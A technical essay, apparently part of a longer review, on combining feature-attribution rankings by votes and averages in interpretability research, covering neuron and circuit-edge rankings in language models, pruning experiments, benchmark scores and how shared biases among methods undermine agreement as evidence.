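Forecasting research supports this account. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) describes Smith and Wallis's finding that a simple average can beat estimated weights when the optimal weights are close to equal. According to *Forecast combinations*, the possible gain over equal weights is often too small to offset estimation error. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) adds that standard tests of forecast accuracy cannot reliably distinguish estimated weights from simpler ones.

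Equal weights are the natural choice when nothing distinguishes the voters in advance. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers such a case, with voters that are separately trained copies of one model. Attribution methods are not interchangeable in this way, and an equal vote gives a bad method as much influence as a good one. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) found that equal weights did well on average but did not limit the worst-case loss. Weighting each forecaster by the inverse of its recent error reduced the average error and cut the worst-case loss from 9.7% to 2.8%. Those weights were close to equal almost everywhere, except where one forecaster was clearly better.

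Attribution has an advantage over economic forecasting because an engineer can perturb an input as often as computing resources allow, while an economist has to wait for new outcomes. This may be why Decker and colleagues' fitted weights held up on fresh perturbations, although estimated weights often fail in economics. The advantage is smaller when each measurement of the target ranking takes a lot of computation, or when the weights have to apply to inputs the engineer has not measured.

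A reasonable approach is to remove near-copies among the methods, start from equal weights, and then fit weights to the metric closest to the target ranking's intervention. The engineer can move the fitted weights halfway back towards equal and compare the result with equal weights and with the best single method on fresh inputs. If the weighted vote does not clearly beat the equal vote, the equal vote is preferable because it is easier to explain and has fewer ways to go wrong. If neither vote clearly beats the best single method, using that method alone is the better choice.

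## Votes on neurons and circuit edges in language models

In a language model, the ranked items are neurons, attention heads and the connections between them. They far outnumber the columns in a table, many do nearly the same job, and the effect of a single one can be too small to measure. But an engineer can test a combined ranking directly by switching off any set of them and observing the output.

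### Small effects, redundant neurons and short lists

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, has 250,880 neurons in its feed-forward layers. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, removed some of them and measured how much the loss rose on the model's written reasoning. The median effect of one neuron was 0.000024, below the 0.0001 that rounding error alone can produce. Mishra also ranked the neurons on two halves of the data. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.06 for single neurons, 0.37 for groups of 30 and 0.78 for groups of 100. Several attribution methods may still agree on an order for single neurons, but this experiment could not show whether that order is right.

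The effects of removing neurons individually also did not add up to the effect of removing them as a group. Removing 100 neurons together raised the loss in 45 of 50 groups, but the sum of the neurons' individual effects was negative in all 50. Mishra concludes that the effects of individual neurons cancel, although rounding errors in measurements this small may contribute.

Some neurons matter only as a group. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for neurons that attribution repeatedly selects together, in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. One group of six makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Removing any one of the six does almost no damage, but removing all six shifts the predicted probabilities by a median KL divergence of 4.99, where 0 means no change. Keeping the six plus four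 generally important neurons, while removing the rest of the 86,016 neurons in the same layers, shifts them by only 0.05.

All six neurons belong near the bottom if the target ranking comes from removing one neuron at a time, but near the top if it comes from removing groups or from keeping only the selected neurons. The stated intervention therefore has to specify what happens to the other neurons. Shilov and colleagues run both kinds of group test. They call a group necessary if removing it changes the prediction, and sufficient if keeping it while removing the other neurons in its layers preserves the prediction. Groups this small are not typical, however. With at most 128 neurons per group, the method could explain the contribution of at least one layer on only 10.3% of new prompts.

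Redundant neurons can also split the vote. Suppose $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ are interchangeable, and three methods each rank a different one of them first and neuron $b$ second. If first place earns two points and second place one, $b$ wins with three points, although every method ranks an $a$ neuron first. If the engineer ranks the three $a$ neurons as one item, that item wins with six points.

Attention heads are much larger than neurons, and their effects can be measured one at a time, but their ranking depends on which tokens the engineer scores. Mishra ranked the heads of four models by their effect on the final answer and by their effect on the reasoning before it. The two rankings correlated at only 0.12 to 0.35. The reasoning has usually stated the answer already, so the model can copy it, and removing a head hardly changes the loss on the answer. When Mishra pruned about 40 of 336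 heads in the two smaller models, accuracy was 28 and 32 percentage points lower with the answer-based ranking than with the reasoning-based one. Results for the two larger models were inconclusive. Methods in a vote should therefore all score the same tokens.

Testing every neuron or edge by intervention is usually too slow. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) recommends using attribution rankings to propose edges, then testing the selected ones by intervention. A vote among rankings can help with this selection. Usually only the top of the combined ranking matters for finding a mechanism, and only the bottom for pruning.

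### Agreement among six neuron rankings

Early work on neuron votes did not include such a test. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) compared six ways of finding the neurons in BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R that represent a concept, such as plural nouns. These older language models each have twelve layers of 768 neurons.

Two of the methods use activation statistics. Probeless uses the difference between two average activations, which the first section called the concept difference. IoU measures how often a neuron's high activations coincide with the concept. The other four train a classifier to detect the concept from the activations and take the ranking from the classifier. Lasso pushes most of the classifier's weights to zero, Ridge spreads weight over correlated neurons, and LCA combines the two. Gaussian fits a normal distribution to the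 activations and adds the most useful neuron at each step.

Fan and colleagues took the top $s$ neurons from each method, with $s$ set to 10, 30 and 50. They measured the overlap between two such lists $S_i$ and $S_j$ as the number of shared neurons divided by the number that appear in either list. A method's AvgOverlap is its mean overlap with the other methods:

$$\text{AvgOverlap}_i = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \frac{|S_i \cap S_j|}{|S_i \cup S_j|},$$

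where $M$ is the number of methods. NeuronVote first merges the lists by a Borda count, in which a neuron earns $s$ minus its position in each list that contains it. If $S_{\text{best}}$ is the merged list, then

$$\text{NeuronVote}_i = \frac{|S_i \cap S_{\text{best}}|}{|S_i \cup S_{\text{best}}|}.$$

Each method is compared only with the other methods. Suppose three other methods list $(a,b,c)$, $(a,c,d)$ and $(b,a,e)$. Counting positions from zero, $a$ earns 8 points, $b$ 5, $c$ 3, and $d$ and $e$ 1 each, so the merged list is $(a,b,c)$. A method that lists $(a,b,f)$ has a NeuronVote of 0.5, because two of the four distinct neurons across its list and the merged list appear in both. Its overlaps with the three original lists are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5, so its AvgOverlap is 0.4. Fan and colleagues wanted NeuronVote to reward a method whose first choice the others endorse, but the order of a method's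 own list does not affect its score, so $(f,b,a)$ would also score 0.5.

These are the average scores for parts of speech in BERT:

| Method | AvgOverlap | NeuronVote |
|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.269 | 0.532 |
| LCA | 0.258 | 0.514 |
| Lasso | 0.240 | 0.473 |
| IoU | 0.156 | 0.365 |
| Ridge | 0.177 | 0.362 |
| Gaussian | 0.086 | 0.169 |
| Random neurons | 0.021 | 0.021 |

In one comparison on BERT, Probeless and LCA shared 66% of their top neurons, although Probeless uses a difference of averages and LCA uses a trained classifier. Other pairs agreed much less, and Ridge's overlap with other methods was at most 29%.

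The scores measure agreement between methods, not correctness. Fan and colleagues assume that neurons found by several methods are more informative, but they concede that a "lobby" of similar methods could skew the result. They also trained a new classifier on each method's top neurons, a common check that they consider biased towards classifier-based methods. With 30 neurons, accuracy was 95% for Ridge's selection, 93% for Lasso's, 92% for Probeless's and 91% for IoU's. Ridge came first of four on this check but fifth of six on NeuronVote. Randomly chosen neurons gave 81% accuracy with 30 neurons and 92% with 100, so information about parts of speech is spread widely through the model. Neither NeuronVote nor this check shows which neurons the model uses, and Fan and colleagues did not remove any neurons to see whether the model's output changed.

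Agreement also depended on the layer. In BERT, LCA's NeuronVote fell from 0.544 in layer 6 to 0.391 in layer 12. In RoBERTa's last layer, Ridge scored 0.510 and LCA 0.380. Fan and colleagues suspect that neurons in the last layers are highly correlated. This would be consistent with vote splitting, since Lasso tends to keep only a few neurons from a correlated set and other methods may keep different ones.

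In some recent work, researchers still evaluate explanations without intervening on the model. Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026), in *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience*, take a weighted average of six attribution methods inside the language model ModernBERT. They use the average to train a network that generates explanations, and they evaluate those explanations on stability and sparseness.

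### Averaging edge scores on a circuit benchmark

Circuit researchers share a benchmark that does use interventions, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB). A circuit is a part of the network that accounts for its behaviour on one task. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a circuit as a graph whose nodes are typically attention heads and feed-forward blocks. An edge carries information from one node to another.

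One of the benchmark's tasks is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Each input has a counterfactual version with a different correct answer. To test a circuit, the benchmark sets everything outside it to the values from the counterfactual input. It then measures $m$, the lead of the original answer over the counterfactual one in the model's raw scores. The faithfulness of circuit $C$ in network $N$ is

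$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit. If the lead is 4 for the full network, −4 for the empty circuit and 2 for the circuit under test, the faithfulness is 6/8, or 0.75. A lead of 6 gives 1.25. As *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) explains, the score exceeds 1 whenever the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does.

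An attribution method scores every edge, and the benchmark builds circuits of increasing size from the highest-scoring edges. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. Higher is better, and circuits that perform the task better than the model raise it further. Circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1. Lower is better, because it means the circuits behave more like the model.

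*Matryoshka attribution* identifies two weaknesses of CPR. Very high faithfulness at some sizes can hide poor faithfulness at others, and large circuits account for most of the area. Circuits with up to 5% of the edges cover only about 5% of the size range, although small circuits are usually the most interesting. A random order of edges scores about 0.25 only because faithfulness rises to 1 as the circuit grows from half the network to all of it.

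Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, tested whether combining methods improves these scores. The direct way to score an edge is to replace its value with the one from the counterfactual input and rerun the model, but this takes a separate run for each edge. Edge attribution patching (EAP) approximates the effect with gradients. Two variants use integrated gradients, EAP-IG-inputs over the inputs and EAP-IG-activations over the activations. The team averaged the scores from EAP and its two variants.

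They also used edge pruning, a slower method that trains a mask to decide which edges to keep. Their version starts training from the EAP-IG-inputs scores, which they call a warm start. Finally, they averaged the scores from all four methods. These are the CPR scores on the benchmark's private test set for two small models, GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5, on the name task and on multiple-choice questions:

| Method | GPT-2, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | Average |
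|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.15 | 1.59 |
| Average of three EAP variants | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 | 1.59 |
| Warm-started edge pruning | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 | 1.75 |
| Average of all four | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 1.83 |

Averaging the three EAP variants gave the same overall score as the best variant alone, so the private results do not support the team's claim of "consistent improvements". The average did better on both name tasks and much worse on multiple choice. The multiple-choice results are less certain because that test set has only 50 questions, compared with 1,000 for the name task. On the public test set, which also has 50 questions, the same average scored 0.99 instead of 0.79.

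The four-method average improved on EAP-IG-inputs by 0.24. But warm-started edge pruning, one of the four methods, scored 1.75 alone, and averaging added only a little over 0.08 to that, mostly on Qwen-2.5's name task. On the public set, the average improved on edge pruning by 0.15, though Mondorf and colleagues advise caution with the public-set results because they could not exactly reproduce the baseline scores. On CMD, no combination had a better private-set average than EAP-IG-inputs, which scored 0.03.

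Mondorf and colleagues also tried a weighted average, the maximum and the minimum of the scores. They report that the plain mean did best but give no figures for the others. They left out a fifth attribution method, information flow routes, because it was clearly weaker than EAP-IG-inputs.

These combinations average scores instead of voting on ranks. The team treats the three EAP variants as comparable because all three approximate the same replacement effect. Edge pruning is different because its mask values run from 0 to 1 and have no sign. The team added signs from either the EAP-IG-inputs scores or a gradient, but describes no rescaling of the values. If the EAP scores were typically much smaller, edge pruning would dominate the average despite the equal weights.

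In September 2026, a single method, *Matryoshka attribution*, led the benchmark's leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. These averages are not comparable with the 1.83 because they cover more models and tasks than Mondorf and colleagues' three pairs. Matryoshka attribution learns one ranking for all circuit sizes. At each training step it picks a random size, keeps roughly that many of the top-scoring edges, sets the rest to their counterfactual values, and adjusts the scores to strengthen the original answer. It trains on almost the same quantity that CPR measures, which helps its score but is also sensible when that quantity is the engineer's target. Because this method is so far ahead, giving weaker methods an equal vote would probably lower the score.

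### A Borda vote tested by pruning

In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) tested a true rank vote on neurons in five language models with about 1 to 12 billion parameters. They define a neuron as one row of a weight matrix, which produces one number in a layer's output. Each model has between 0.4 and 3.5 million of these rows. They ranked each model's rows by LRP, by integrated gradients, and by the average of each row's two ranks, which is an equally weighted Borda count.

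They then set the lowest-ranked rows to zero, without retraining, and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity shows how badly a model predicts the next token, so a good ranking keeps it low after pruning. These are the results with 10% and 30% of the rows zeroed:

| Model | Intact | LRP, 10% | Integrated gradients, 10% | Vote, 10% | LRP, 30% | Integrated gradients, 30% | Vote, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
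| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 16.5 | 29.3 | 39.7 | 31.7 | 288 | 603 | 149 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 13.3 | 33.9 | 25.6 | 257 | 599 | 993 | 120 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 10.6 | 219 | 18.3 | 16.2 | 830 | 98 | 66 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.6 | 39.9 | 33.0 | 28.8 | 724 | 229 | 187 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 19.0 | 36.3 | 57.1 | 46.1 | 514 | 135 | 141 |

With 30% of rows pruned, the vote beat the better of its two members on four of the five models. With 10% pruned, it did so on two. The 10% results matter more in practice because pruning 30% severely degrades the models. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, for instance, average accuracy on eight standard tasks fell from 0.67 to 0.39 when the vote chose the 30% to prune, and to 0.32 when random rows were zeroed.

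At 10%, integrated gradients alone also kept a higher average accuracy than the vote on all five models. The difference was under 0.01 on four of them and 0.20 on LLaMA-3.2-3B.

In the vote's results on LLaMA-3.2-3B, perplexity rose from 16 with 5% of the rows zeroed to 257 with 10% and 323 with 15%, but oddly fell to 75 with 25%. The effects of zeroing separate rows are evidently not additive here either. Eswar and colleagues ran each attribution method only once per setting, so it is unclear how much such figures vary.

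They also zeroed the highest-ranked rows, a test in which higher perplexity indicates a better ranking. With 30% of rows zeroed, the vote never beat the better of its two members. This is weak evidence, however, because perplexity was nearly always above 100,000. A model that guesses uniformly among LLaMA 3's roughly 128,000 tokens has a perplexity of about 128,000, and most of these models did worse than that.

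To find out where the vote's advantage at 30% came from, the team compared it with several controls:

| Lowest-ranked rows zeroed, at the 30% setting | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Vote of LRP and integrated gradients | 66 | 187 |
| Integrated gradients alone | 98 | 229 |
| LRP alone | 830 | 724 |
| LRP averaged with shuffled integrated-gradients ranks | 119 | 276 |
| Random rows, same number per layer as LRP | 459 | 649 |
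| Random rows, same number per layer as integrated gradients | 1,301 | 3,239 |
| Only rows in the lowest 30% of both methods | 10.7 | 20.9 |

Shuffled ranks contain no information about the rows, yet averaging them with LRP cut perplexity from 830 to 119 on LLaMA-3.1-8B. Most of the vote's improvement over LRP therefore does not require a second informative method. In the next control, removing random rows did less damage than removing LRP's own rows when each layer lost the same number. This suggests that shuffled ranks helped because LRP chose suitable layers but poor rows within them. The better evidence for the vote is that it achieved lower perplexity than integrated gradients alone (66 against 98 and 187 against 229), which the shuffled average did not.

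The intersection, which zeroes only rows that both methods rank in their lowest 30%, has by far the lowest perplexity. Eswar and colleagues take this as a sign that rows are safe to remove when both methods rank them low, but the intersection also removes fewer rows. Each method's lowest 30% shares about two thirds of its rows with the other's, so the intersection should contain about 20% of all rows. Zeroing the vote's lowest 20% gives a perplexity of 30 on LLaMA-3.1-8B and 69 on Qwen3-8B, so the intersection still looks better. However, the intersection's perplexity on LLaMA-3.1-8B is 10.7, barely above the intact model's 10.6, while zeroing just the vote's lowest 5% gives 12.6. The intersection may therefore have removed far fewer than 20% of the rows, and only a comparison with equal numbers of rows removed could settle whether it selects better ones.

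The number of rows zeroed also matters for the team's claim that rows on which the methods disagree carry a stronger signal. The rows that only LRP puts in its lowest 30% make up about 10% of all rows. Zeroing them on LLaMA-3.1-8B gave a perplexity of 28, much better than the vote's 66, but the vote's perplexity is 16 when it also zeroes only 10%. The same 10% comparison on Qwen3-8B gives 63 for the LRP-only rows and 29 for the vote.

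The same study shows how misleading agreement can be. Eswar and colleagues also ranked rows by three simpler measures: average weight size, average activation, and Wanda, which multiplies weights by the size of their inputs. The table gives each method's average Spearman correlation with the other four on LLaMA-3.1-8B, calculated from the study's pairwise figures, and the perplexity after zeroing its lowest 30%:

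| Method | Average correlation with the other four | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 0.20 | 139,874 |
| Average weight size | 0.20 | about 1,050,000 |
| Wanda | 0.15 | 360,083 |
| LRP | −0.11 | 830 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.18 | 98 |

Integrated gradients agreed least with the other methods but did best in the pruning test. Its rankings were also less stable than Wanda's. The correlation between rankings from 8 and from 128 text samples was 0.965 for integrated gradients and 0.9998 for Wanda. Weighting the votes by either agreement or stability would therefore have favoured Wanda over integrated gradients.

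## How a vote amplifies bias that the methods share

If several methods make the same error on the same items, a vote keeps that error and removes the random noise that sometimes offsets it.

### Why voting makes a shared error more certain

Suppose the target puts item A one unit above item B. Every method overrates B by 1.25 units and adds its own independent random noise, with a standard deviation of 1, to the gap. On average the methods then put B ahead by 0.25 units, and a single method puts A first only when its noise favours A by more than that, about 40% of the time. Voting cancels the noise but leaves the bias. Because each method is right less than half the time, the jury theorem implies that adding methods makes the majority less accurate. A majority of five such methods is right 31.7% of the time, and a majority of twenty-five 15.4%.

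Average accuracy can hide how a vote amplifies shared bias. Suppose the bias affects a fifth of the pairs, and each method is 80% accurate on the rest.

| Pairs | One method | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 | Very large majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaffected (80%) | 0.80 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Affected (20%) | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| All | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.80 |

The vote looks better overall than any single method, but its results on the affected pairs get steadily worse. If those pairs involve the feature an audit is meant to find, the vote makes the audit less likely to succeed.

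Copies cause a different problem, because they reduce the accuracy gained by voting. A majority vote of five independent methods, each with an accuracy of 0.7, has an accuracy of 0.837. If three of the five are copies of one another, they form a majority on every pair, so the other two have no influence and the accuracy stays at 0.7. If only two are copies, the accuracy is 0.784, the same as for three independent methods.

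### The variance floor and the effective number of votes

Most related methods are neither independent nor exact copies. For averages such as Borda's mean positions, Käso's formula for an equal average, given earlier, covers what lies in between. If every error has variance $\sigma^2$ and every two errors have correlation $\rho$, the average covariance is $\rho\sigma^2$, and the formula becomes

$$V = \rho\,\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{N}.$$

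The first term is a floor that no number of methods can lower. Independent methods would have a combined variance of $\sigma^2/N$, so the vote is worth as much as

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\sigma^2}{V} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent methods.

| Error correlation | 3 methods | 5 methods | 10 methods | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 |
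| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Ten methods with a pairwise correlation of 0.5 count as 1.8 independent votes, so their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than agreement between two independent methods.

These figures assume that the errors average zero. If all the methods overrate one item by $b$, its expected squared error is $b^2 + V$, and adding methods does not reduce $b^2$.

The accuracy of a majority vote on a pair also has a ceiling, which depends on how the methods share their errors. Suppose that all methods give the same answer on half the pairs and answer independently on the other half. If each method has an accuracy of 0.7 on both halves, a majority vote of nine methods has an accuracy of 0.80, and adding more methods cannot raise it above 0.85.

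### Where shared errors come from

**Baselines.** A feature that already equals its baseline or replacement value scores zero under integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, occlusion and SHAP. For example, if a loan applicant has no missed payments and every feature has a baseline of zero, all four methods give missed payments a score of zero, even if the clean record is the main reason the model prefers this applicant to an average one. Matching the baselines before the vote makes the methods comparable but also makes them share this error. The error is harmless only if the target intervention uses the same baseline as its replacement value.

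**Unnatural inputs.** *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) points out that zero vectors, random tokens and arbitrary masks are unlike a language model's training data. When they replace the original tokens, the change in output partly reflects how the model extrapolates. Occlusion and SHAP both replace tokens this way, so they can share this error. The team trains the model with masked tokens from the start so that missing tokens are familiar to it, but that does not help an engineer who has to explain an existing model.

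The longest-running dispute is over methods that pass credit backwards through the network by modified rules. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that some popular methods produced heatmaps that depended on neither the model nor the training data. The paper compared such methods to edge detectors, which highlight outlines in an image without needing a model.

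*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) extended the test to many propagation methods and found that the results of nearly all of them depended little on the network's later layers. The exceptions were DeepLIFT and the basic LRP rule. The fault is easiest to see in rules that pass on only positive contributions. Suppose each layer has two units. The left unit passes 80% of its credit to the left unit below and 20% to the right one, while the right unit passes 60% to the left and 40% to the right. The table shows how the credit (left / right) changes for two classes that start from different output units.

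| Layers passed | Class 1 | Class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 |
| 1 | 80 / 20 | 60 / 40 |
| 2 | 76 / 24 | 72 / 28 |
| 3 | 75.2 / 24.8 | 74.4 / 25.6 |

After three layers, the explanations for the two classes are almost the same. A long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which maps every starting vector to the same direction. DeepLIFT avoids this convergence because it lets positive and negative credit mix. Guided backpropagation and deconvolution discard negative values during the backward pass. This also makes them insensitive to later layers, but by a different mechanism.

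On 200 ImageNet photographs, the affected methods gave almost identical heatmaps for the correct class and for a randomly chosen one. Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people had noticed this because standard test images usually contain only one object. If most of the methods in a vote had this flaw, they would agree strongly with each other, and the vote would return nearly the same ranking for every class.

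Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) complicate this verdict in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They tested the scores by replacing image regions with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants clearly beat saliency, input × gradient and integrated gradients, although guided backpropagation does poorly when researchers randomise the model's weights. Binder and colleagues give two reasons for the conflict. First, the randomisation test rewards any heatmap that changes, so pure noise passes it. Second, randomising the later layers leaves part of the model's behaviour intact, since no later layer can respond to an input feature that the earlier layers ignore, so a faithful explanation should stay partly the same.

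Insensitivity to later layers is therefore a serious shared bias when the target ranking is specific to one class, but it may matter less when the ranking is meant to show which regions the network responds to at all. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that these methods show the information used in a prediction and do not score inputs. If so, they measure a different quantity and don't belong in the vote.

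In a transformer, attention weights determine how much information the model takes from each token. According to *Playing the network backward* (2026), two sets of propagation rules treat these weights as fixed and pass credit only through the content being read, while a third, AttnLRP, also passes credit through the weights. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) describes the same omission in one of the rule sets. Suppose a token determines whether the model copies the first of two numbers, 10, or the second, 2. Changing that token changes the output by 8, but a rule that treats the attention weights as fixed gives the token no credit for that change.

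LRP variants have shared other omissions. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) shows that existing rules leave out the signals that encode each token's position. It constructs a task that depends only on position, and these rules give every token in it a score of zero. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early implementations did not redistribute credit through the feed-forward blocks. Several LRP variants can therefore agree because they omit the same signals or components.

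All the methods in a vote usually explain the same trained model. If two features are nearly interchangeable, another training run might produce an equally accurate model that ranks them in the opposite order. *The Attribution Impossibility* gives a computer-checked proof that, under these conditions, no ranking can be faithful, stable across such models and complete. Relying on one model becomes a shared error when someone uses the combined ranking to draw conclusions about the data, but not when the target is an intervention on that particular model.

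### How SHAP and integrated gradients can agree and be uninformative

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that agreement between SHAP and integrated gradients may not be good evidence, even though they use different procedures, because both methods are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline output. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

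The one-feature models $f(x) = |x - 0.5|$ and $g(x) = -|x - 0.5|$ each give the same output at the input $x = 1$ as at the baseline $x = 0$, so every complete method gives the feature a score of zero in both. Yet a small increase in $x$ from 1 raises $f$ and lowers $g$. By linearity, the same thing happens when either function is one term in a sum with many features.

The general theorem states that, for any score and any behaviour near the input, some model behaves that way locally and receives that score from every complete and linear method with the same baseline. All of these methods can therefore give misleading scores for the same model. No rule that uses the scores to infer local behaviour, such as whether raising a feature raises the output, can guarantee better results than guessing. The theorem assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood around the input,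 and that the model can take a range of simple piecewise linear shapes there. Ordinary neural networks meet the second condition.

This is a worst-case result, but Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then checked whether each method's attributions could be used to tell which direction of change in a feature raises the output, and whether the output responds to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were near chance in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but all the methods were near chance on images. In an equal vote, SHAP and several versions of integrated gradients could therefore have outvoted the more informative methods.

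The result depends on the target. If the intervention sets a feature to the baseline and the model is a sum of one-feature functions, complete and linear methods give exactly the right answer. Sarpong and Commey cite the theorem to explain why attribution methods disagree, but it is just as relevant to methods that agree.

### Does a majority among methods indicate faithfulness?

Kamp and colleagues studied this question in December 2025, using the random-label test described in the first section. They trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT on three datasets of sequences with random labels, using ten random seeds for each. One dataset mixed a noun, a determiner and full stops, one consisted of full stops and commas, and one contained twenty different punctuation marks in random order. The team recorded which token each of six attribution methods ranked first in each of 1,000 test sequences.

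They compared the resulting distributions by Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. It gives three measures of bias:

- **Bias-cons** is the average distance between training runs with different seeds, so it shows how much the preference depends on the run.
- **Bias-agg** is the distance between a method's distribution, pooled over all runs, and a uniform one. It includes any preference of the model itself.
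- **Bias-attr** is a method's average distance from the other methods, so it shows how much of an outlier the method is.

If a majority indicates faithfulness, outliers should be the most biased methods, and those closest to the rest should be the least biased. The first half held up. The biggest outlier also had the highest Bias-agg in all six combinations of model and dataset for position, and in four of six for word preferences. The second half did not, since Kamp and colleagues found no clear pattern among the methods closest to the rest. Their position results for full stops and commas show why this matters:

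| Method | BERT, distance from uniform | BERT, distance from other methods | ModernBERT, distance from uniform | ModernBERT, distance from other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Input × gradient | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Integrated gradients × input | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| LIME | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
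| Integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.26 |

For both models, the biggest outlier was the most biased method, but the second biggest was the least biased (integrated gradients on BERT, LIME on ModernBERT). Dropping the two biggest outliers would therefore have removed the least biased method along with the most biased one.

Even the positive half of the answer is partly a result of arithmetic, because when most methods are fairly close to uniform, the one furthest from uniform will tend to be furthest from the others too. Bias-attr also cannot detect a bias that all six methods share, because it would be zero if they all preferred the same position equally.

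A second experiment shows that such a bias is hard to interpret. Kamp and colleagues trained the models to recognise causal statements in three-sentence texts, and presented the sentences in every possible order. Both models learned the task almost perfectly. On BERT, the attributions slightly favoured the last sentence, especially in texts without causal statements. This bias may come from BERT or from the methods, and comparing the methods with one another cannot determine which.

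### Lobbies and circular validation

Fan and colleagues concede that similar methods can form a majority, which they call a "lobby". A lobby would lower the agreement score of any new method that ranks neurons differently, whether or not the new method was right. They propose including many methods with different theoretical foundations and looking for lobbies in a heatmap of the overlap between each pair of methods.

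Fan and colleagues describe the three highest-scoring of their six methods as methodologically diverse. But two of those three, Lasso and LCA, differ only in how they penalise a classifier's weights, and they shared up to 64% of their top neurons. A heatmap of the overlap between methods can't show whether they agree because they are accurate or because they share an error, since both cases appear as a block of high overlap.

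Using agreement to validate methods is also circular. Fan and colleagues treat the top scorer, Probeless, as the most reliable, but their scoring is based on the assumption that shared neurons are more informative, so the scores cannot be used to test it. If all six methods had made the same mistake, their overlap would have been higher and the validation would have looked stronger.

The same circular reasoning occurs when an engineer selects methods that agree, combines them, and then cites their agreement as support for the combined ranking. A test against measured effects is informative because it can fail. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* reported mostly negative results from such a test.

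A good method can be an outlier. In the pruning experiments of the previous section, integrated gradients agreed least with the other methods but performed best. Fan and colleagues expect that a method which finds an entirely different set of neurons is "more theoretical than practical". Such a method may indeed be rare, but a method can be an outlier without differing that much.

### How much agreement between dissimilar methods is worth

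It would be wrong to conclude that agreement means nothing. If two methods work differently and each is better than chance, their agreement on a pair is evidence that the order is right. Let each method have accuracy $p$, let $q = 1-p$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their errors on the pair. Then

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{p^2 + \rho\,pq}{p^2 + q^2 + 2\rho\,pq}.$$

For two methods with an accuracy of 0.7, this gives:

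| Error correlation | How often they agree | Probability of being right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 84% |
| 0.2 | 66% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 79% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 72% |
| 1 | 100% | 70% |

Among equally accurate methods, the more often two agree, the less evidence each agreement provides. Agreement from a second, independent method raises the probability that the shared answer is correct from 70% to 84%, while agreement from a closely related method barely changes it.

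A small chance of a bias common to all the methods limits the value of unanimity much more. Suppose that on 10% of pairs a common fault makes every method wrong, and that on the rest each method is independently right 80% of the time. When two or three methods agree unanimously, they are right 81% of the time, compared with 75% for five methods and 49% for ten. Ten independent methods would rarely all agree on an ordinary pair, so unanimity among ten suggests that something other than the target has made them agree. The majority of ten is still right on almost 90% of all pairs, but unanimity does not justify near certainty.

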